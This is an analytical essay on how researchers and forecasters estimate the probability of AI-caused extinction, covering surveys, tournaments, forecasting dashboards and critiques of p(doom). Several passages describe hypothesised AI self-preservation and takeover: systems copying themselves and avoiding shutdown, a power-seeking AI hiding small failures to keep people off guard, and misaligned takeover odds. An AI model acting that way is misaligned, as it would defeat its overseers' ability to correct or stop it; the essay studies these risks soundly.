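In September 2026 AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which summed up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were about two years old by then, so they are better evidence of how opinion changed after 2023 than of what researchers believe now. The page announcing the survey calls it the largest at the time, but the same page lists the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

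Changing the audience can affect estimates more than any of these changes of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending an event at Harvard, and their median answer before it began was in the 40% to 60% range. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years later. They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question included the extra word "unimpeded". It is therefore unclear how much each of these differences contributed to the gap from 5%.

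Adding respondents to a survey doesn't help if they all learned the answer from the same source. Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The answers were largely similar, but Kauk warns that they are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. Counting the models as 241 more experts would partly count the human surveys twice.

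### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

People in the tournament may have failed to change their minds because they hadn't listened properly. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community.

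In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussion. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining disagreement. The researchers picked people who disagreed strongly, so these medians don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

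Participants then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The worried group also cared about progress in alignment research and about a war between major powers, which might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy.

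Karger's interview gives the sceptics' numbers for the METR question. They thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding, and it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If they were consistent, the absence of a finding should have lowered it only to about 0.09%, since

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

The answer to the question could therefore multiply their estimate by ten, but they were 99% sure that it would hardly change the estimate. By the study's measure, one of the best short-term cruxes would on average close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Because this average is based on what participants expected to happen, a finding that the sceptics considered very unlikely could close more of the gap.

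Despite the gap between their headline numbers, the two groups agreed on a lot. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Bad outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The groups disagreed sharply about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

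Karger concluded that much of the dispute is about timing. That is probably right, but the 1,000-year question both extended the deadline and included a wider range of outcomes. Some of the increase in the sceptics' median, from 0.12% to 30%, must come from counting disasters that people survive, and we can't tell how much from the two medians.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group put more trust in arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One reader replied that anyone predicting a break with the past needs more steps to explain it, even if they have no preference for such arguments. Another thought that if a long argument can't persuade people with good forecasting records to put the risk at even 1% or 2%, its supporters should trust it less. That is right, but how much less depends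 on whether a good record implies good judgment about unprecedented technology, which the two sides also dispute.

### Finding questions worth asking

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically for cruxes. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that probability. The interviews produced 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

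Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate a value of information, which is high only if an event is both reasonably likely and would change someone's estimate a lot. They expressed it as a percentage of the highest possible value:

| Question | Source | Value of information |
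|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success of OpenAI's "superalignment" project | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
| Computer passes a strict Turing test | Forecasting site | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The comparison favors the interview questions a little, because people choose questions that interest them, not necessarily those that would best predict extinction. It still shows that following popular forecasts is a poor way to learn about the risk. But the averages for both groups were small, and even the best question offered only about 6% of the maximum.

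The ratings came from only eight people, all fairly sceptical about the danger. The experts seemed to learn more from questions about alignment, but the samples were too small to be sure. A government that wanted early warnings would have to decide who they were meant to persuade.

### Two expert panels from 2026

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate results for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe were:

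| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Like Carlsmith's premises, the scenarios separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be.

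Calculating one overall number requires the probabilities of the scenarios. *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, reports that experts on average gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the middle scenario's risk lies between the other two, the overall chance by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This range is only a rough guide because it mixes averages with medians and uses older scenario probabilities, and a reader has argued that the institute misreported the answers behind those probabilities.

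The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62%, the public 35% and superforecasters 70%. Evidently, many superforecasters can expect serious AI accidents and still doubt that any will end humanity.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from misinformation to loss of control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The team could track invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey.

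"Catastrophic" here means any of the following: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. An AI-driven financial crash could therefore qualify without killing anyone. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. That looks hard to reconcile with the other panel's estimate of 62% for a far milder disaster over a much longer period.

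The two results don't strictly conflict. A single cyberattack could count under several of the MIT headings, which would put the total well below 85%, and the institute's panel wasn't asked about intangible damage. The MIT experts may also have included disasters in which AI played only a small part. One reader wondered how much the MIT experts' answers would have changed if the questions had covered every cause. The institute's panel did consider every cause for its own kind of catastrophe, and in the rapid scenario the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

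### Comparing different outcomes

These studies produce numbers that people often put side by side, although they measure different things:

| Study | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (worried) |
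| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| MIT, 2026 | A million deaths, $100 billion or severe intangible harm | About 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Changing the outcome that forecasters are asked about can even reverse their ranking of risks. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

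Estimates for different outcomes can still be compared when one outcome includes the other. If AI kills everyone within five years, it has also killed more than 10% of people, so an expert who gives a 10% chance to the broader catastrophe can't consistently give more than 10% to that kind of extinction. That estimate doesn't limit the probability they can give to a takeover that leaves people alive. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, which is about twelve times the superforecasters' 2.13% for mass death. The two groups probably disagree, but because these are different outcomes, someone would have to ask both groups the same question to find out by how much.

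## Comparing forecasts with events, and whether extinction odds can be tested

Many of the people who forecast extinction also forecast nearer events, and some of those have now happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened on four tests of AI:

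| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Most of the misses have the same cause, which is that language models generally improved faster than expected. The four results are therefore closer to a single surprise, and favour the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

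The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

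### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
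| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
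| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the two benchmarks, Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most other forecasters. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

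Todd chose the questions, and many of the misses again have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. People who forecast over a shorter period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that in one survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

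### From capabilities to extinction

A bad record on capabilities affects an extinction estimate through the premises about timing. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave fast AI progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of extinction at 2% if progress was fast and 0.2% if it was slow. The overall estimate would be

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%,

which happens to be the superforecasters' median (the inputs are invented). If fast progress now looks 90% likely, the estimate should rise to 1.8%. Someone who was badly wrong about the speed of AI, and has not changed their extinction estimate at all, should be able to explain why speed doesn't matter to it.

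The 2% is a separate judgement about whether powerful AI systems would turn against people and win, and no benchmark score tests it. This may explain why short-range accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk in the tournament, although a weak correlation could easily go undetected with 38 questions, most of them not about AI.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues from the psychologist Steven Pinker's forecasting record, quoting his doubts in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable. The 2022 debate was partly about whether larger models would learn to answer questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 answered them easily. Pinker's record is a good reason to distrust his next forecast that AI is about to stop improving, but it isn't evidence about whether a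 more intelligent system would want power. Similarly, company leaders have predicted the dates of new capabilities fairly well, but this doesn't support Amodei's 25%.

### No past cases, no theory and no track record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of AI extinction risk, though they don't object to researchers making them. They reason that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so a forecaster must be able to defend the estimate to a sceptic. They know of only three ways to do that, and think all three fail for AI.

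An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents, and using different data might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

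Scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid although no human has seen such an impact. They use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some models assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids and doesn't address loss of control. Arguments like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of a series of premises, don't supply such a theory, because the forecaster still has to choose the probabilities.

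Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is not enough to justify trust in a very different kind of forecast, because the skill may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced an alien landing, they say, nobody should believe it without evidence. They also argue that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from zero to 100%. F reports them exactly, but G never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

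That number depends heavily on the set-up, in which F and G answer different questions and most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events where G's floor matters, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough, because G would expect ten of the events to happen and only about five would. A tournament that asked about many rare events could therefore detect people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call the habit undetectable, but their point about elections and aliens still holds, because someone could be accurate about rare floods and wrong about AI.

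Some suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high, both because people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting, and because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. The scoring rule doesn't inflate the estimate, though. A forecaster who finds 1% and 0.01% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%, which is also the correct credence for a single event.

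Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because earlier research found that subject experts forecast less accurately. The 2025 results weaken that argument, since the experts were as accurate as the superforecasters overall and more accurate on AI.

### The objection in autumn 2026

Responding to Hubinger's figure, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and argued that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. The criticism is right about Hubinger's number, which was published without a derivation. But Shendruk also says that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, and on the tournament's resolved questions they were much better. Educated members of the public scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile would have.

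Shendruk also changes Hubinger's deadline from "within the next decade" to 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about a 4% chance over the four years to 2030, so the change more than doubles the risk claimed for that period.

The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to have them define an outcome, set a deadline and wait. Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, did this with experts, but the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is no use if the outcome is that everybody dies. Harford also doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes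 or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 5% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses or a gradual loss of control.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Rubio's odds come from a betting market, the 2028 nomination will settle them, and anyone can check how accurate such markets were in past elections. Alexander's estimate has no date, as Pinker points out, so nothing that happens while people are still alive could prove it wrong. Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points" fits a figure such as 5.14%, calculated by multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises, better than it fits "one in five", which claims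 very little precision.

### Deciding without a number

Defenders of these estimates reply that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to give a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If *p* is the chance without the measure, it is worth its cost when

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $10 billion, which means p > 0.2%.

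A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the chance is below 0.2%. It doesn't need a precise estimate to decide, because advisers who put the chance at 1% and at 30% would both recommend the measure. An adviser who put it at 0.01% would not, and the government would then have to decide whom to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, who helped build the browser version of Carlsmith's model, replied in the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to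 limit freedom. This is a political principle, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

Wide disagreement is useful information too. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor take the spread as proof that the numbers are guesses. A government can also learn from it that experts have not settled the question, that new evidence could change the answer a lot, and that a plan should be easy to revise. It can't learn any of this from the 3% median alone, which is a reason to publish the whole range.

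Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving probabilities for events that happen only once. Alexander argues that a probability doesn't describe how much information a person has, and doesn't have to. Someone might reasonably give 50% both to heads on a carefully tested coin and to the home side in a match between two teams they have never heard of. One newspaper article could change the second estimate, while ten heads in a row should hardly change the first. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that probabilities for one-off events are legitimate in principle, but they deny that the ones for AI extinction are good enough to act on. A forecaster who wants to persuade them therefore has to say how much evidence is behind the number as well as giving it.

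### Testing whether estimates change sensibly

A person's estimates can also be inconsistent over time, and a reviewer can check this without waiting for 2100. Carlsmith's 2023 essay on "predictable updating" discusses this problem. If you can already tell that you will be more worried once you see very advanced AI up close, you should be more worried now. In general, your credence today must equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one.

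Suppose someone currently puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. They also think there is a 50% chance that AI will outperform most professionals by 2030, and say that this would raise their estimate to 20%. Even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero, today's estimate should be at least 0.5 × 20% = 10%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

There is also a limit on how much a consistent person's estimate should move. If it starts at *p*, the squares of all its later changes should on average add up to no more than p(1 − p). For a starting estimate of 10%, that limit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A rise from 10% to 40% after an alarming news story reaches the limit (0.3² = 0.09), and a fall back to 10% a month later brings the total to 0.18. One such swing is only weak evidence of overreaction, because the limit applies to the average over many cases. But if a group of forecasters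 regularly behaves like this, they are overreacting to the news.

These tests can identify careless forecasters but not accurate ones. Someone who has put the odds of extinction at 1% every year since 2015 would pass both tests, and so would someone who has put them at 90%.

### Starting points from history

Narayanan and Kapoor reject reference classes for AI because none fits well. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, accepts that the fit is loose but uses several classes anyway, as a starting point for people to adjust. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, they give a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 of anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The individual classes differ even more:

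| Reference class | Highest rate of extinction | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a far more capable one appears | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The figures for inventions show how to estimate the rate of something that has never happened. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption for cases with little data, which gives an estimated rate of 0.5/(n + 1) after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions. The lowest estimate for this class, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions, and the highest to about seven broad categories of invention. The estimate therefore changes tenfold depending on how finely inventions are divided, for example whether different types of bomb count separately. Humanity's survival is also weaker evidence of low risk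 than it looks, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if one of the inventions had killed everyone.

Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise still shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low number. The mean for species is more than a thousand times the mean for asteroids and similar threats, so most of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence would be more like a new species or a natural hazard. History can't settle that, but most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half.

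### Forecasting smaller disasters

The most developed attempt at an indirect test is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters of many sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, taking at most one from each model family. At launch in September 2026, these were two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. According to the institute's project page, each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. AIRO repeats this every week and publishes the median of the four models' probabilities.

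The largest disaster on the dashboard kills at least 10% of the world's population. The launch figures, with the forecasts of the institute's human experts from May and June, were:

| By | AI models: catastrophe caused by AI | AI models: catastrophe from any cause | Human experts: catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2% |
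| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 5% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The models also forecast how capable the best AI system would be in March 2027. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%.

The institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster had expected AI to beat that benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the test compares AI with superforecasters' answers from 2024, and that people disagree about how much beating them would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about elections and aliens also applies to AI models.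 The four models, like the 241 that Kauk questioned, are not independent judges, and they can also find published expert forecasts when they search.

AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, and those forecasts can soon be checked against events. It measures severity by deaths, illness or financial damage, so a disaster can reach one of the levels by causing either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford considers the inclusion of smaller harms an advantage, because people can observe them and might learn something about larger ones. The forecasts of mass death are much harder to test, because the probability for the first year is 0.01% and almost every forecaster, including the most worried, expects that year to pass without a catastrophe.

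### From small losses to extinction

Estimating how common large disasters are from data on small ones requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier. A common choice is a power law, in which the share of disasters at least *k* times as deadly as some minimum is k^(−α). A larger α means that large disasters are a smaller share of the total.

As an invented example, suppose AI causes one disaster a year that kills at least 1,000 people, and the death tolls follow a power law with tail exponent α. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, 800,000 times that minimum. If α is 0.5, about one disaster in 900 is that large, and the chance of at least one in 25 years is 2.8%. If α is 1, only one in 800,000 is that large, and the chance is 0.003%. After 25 years of data, an estimate of 0.75 for α would have a standard error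 of about 0.15, which is too large to rule out either 0.5 or 1, so the chance of such a disaster would still be uncertain by a factor of about 900.

Freitas-Groff tried this type of calculation on records of serious AI incidents. Depending on the curve he fitted, the estimated chance of a current AI system killing all eight billion people ranged from zero to 0.1%. He described the fit as tenuous and poor.

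More data would narrow the range only if the same process causes both small and large disasters. Asteroids meet this condition, because a large one obeys the same physics as a small one. Car crashes caused by faulty software and a takeover by a superintelligence have much less in common. A system waiting for a chance to seize power would have reason to avoid small disasters, since they would put people on guard. If ordinary AI accidents became rarer because the systems were getting more competent, the extrapolated risk of catastrophe would fall even as they became better able to take control.

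## What a reviewer needs to know and to see

titotal, who audited the *AI 2027* timelines model, is a computational physicist, not an AI specialist. Plotting curves, reading code and running a model backwards are routine in physics, and they exposed real errors. titotal did less well than the forecasters on a question about AI itself, which trend in task lengths to extend. A reviewer can be well qualified to check one part of an argument and no better than an ordinary reader on the next.

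| Part of the argument | Useful knowledge | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying premises | Probability and statistics | Do Bates's six inputs vary independently? |
| Simulations | Modelling and programming | Does the code compute what its authors intended? |
| How training shapes goals | Machine learning | Does good behaviour in training indicate good goals? |
| How fast AI can improve | Economics | How quickly do ideas get harder to find? |
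| Whether AI could kill or overpower people | Biology, engineering, military and political history | Would anyone survive a given pandemic? |
| Whether the benefits justify the risk | Moral philosophy | Do people not yet born count? |

No reviewer is an expert in every row, and specialist organisations have gaps too. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic had looked mainly at AI research, assuming that danger would show up there first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because METR lacks expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

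Economists face a similar limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of doom into four components and assigns them rough guesses. These were chosen to match the totals that well-known experts had already announced, so they can't support those totals. The paper analyzes how much a society should pay to remove the risk at a given probability, which is a question economists are equipped to answer. It does not predict the true probability.

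A team could assign each premise to a different specialist, but someone would have to make sure that each specialist estimates a probability conditional on the earlier premises. Suppose a machine learning researcher gives a 40% chance that future AI systems will seek power. A security specialist, asked whether such systems would succeed, imagines today's chatbots and answers 2%. The product is 0.8%. If the specialist had imagined the systems the researcher had in mind and answered 40%, the product would have been 16%.

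### Objections with old answers

An able newcomer also has to learn what people have already said. Gowers describes the debate as having layers, where the first is the objections that occur to people when they start thinking about the subject, the second is the standard replies, the third is the replies to those, and so on. He admits he knew little beyond the first layer until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never appeared, and he suspects this was partly because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

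He mainly argued that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The usual reply is that the system needn't want anything in the human sense, because avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for most reward functions, as in the small example with four outcomes. Specialists still dispute whether trained systems resemble the ones in Turner's theorems, and a reviewer who stops at "AI doesn't want anything" hasn't addressed that question.

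A reviewer who knows the replies doesn't have to accept them. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration understood the other side's case well and still barely changed their estimate.

Gowers has agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder is Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the taxonomy of ways AI could kill everyone, who announced that he was giving up mathematical research immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026. Both think that mathematicians' training suits them to the work. One reason to agree is that mathematicians are used to checking whether a theorem's conditions hold in the case at hand, and the power-seeking theorems need that check. To find out whether the conditions hold for a real system, mathematicians would still need help from people who train networks. Tsimerman concedes that something like an international treaty to slow AI development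 would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term.

### The letter from 42 mathematicians

In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026) explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians in particular should speak up because people often ask whether the warnings are just hype from AI companies, and mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying.

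Mathematicians can judge an AI system's proofs without relying on a company's benchmarks, so the claim to independence is sound. The signatories also took it seriously. Terence Tao, who published Green's announcement on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry.

The AI progress that mathematicians have seen bears mainly on how soon very capable AI will arrive. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, complete certainty about that premise would multiply the overall probability of catastrophe by only about 1.5, unless faster arrival also makes later premises more likely. Mathematicians have no special knowledge of how training shapes a system's goals or how governments would react to a first disaster. AI may also improve unusually fast in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof and a model can practise against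 the checker. Fast progress there is weaker evidence of fast progress in subjects where mistakes take years to show up.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

Experts in machine learning don't necessarily know the arguments about catastrophe either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight" (how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for "instrumental convergence" (the idea that Turner's theorems formalise).

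Field's abstract makes the last gap look larger than it was. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

Respondents' beliefs tended to come in two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and develop drives such as self-preservation. Average agreement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), differed sharply by profession:

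| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

A reviewer who knows some statistics can work out from the first column how many safety researchers it represents. Every average that Field gives for them is a multiple of 1/7 (1.29 is 9/7 and 1.57 is 11/7), so there were almost certainly seven. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study, so their answers are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general believe.

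Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew the term that well, probably including the seven safety researchers. Those seven gave the statement an average score of 1.29, which is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. Leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%.

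The direction of cause is harder to establish, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The link is also weak, since the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

The survey also included an experiment that tested more directly whether reading changes opinions. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked the same questions before and after. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and a short extract teaches people little.

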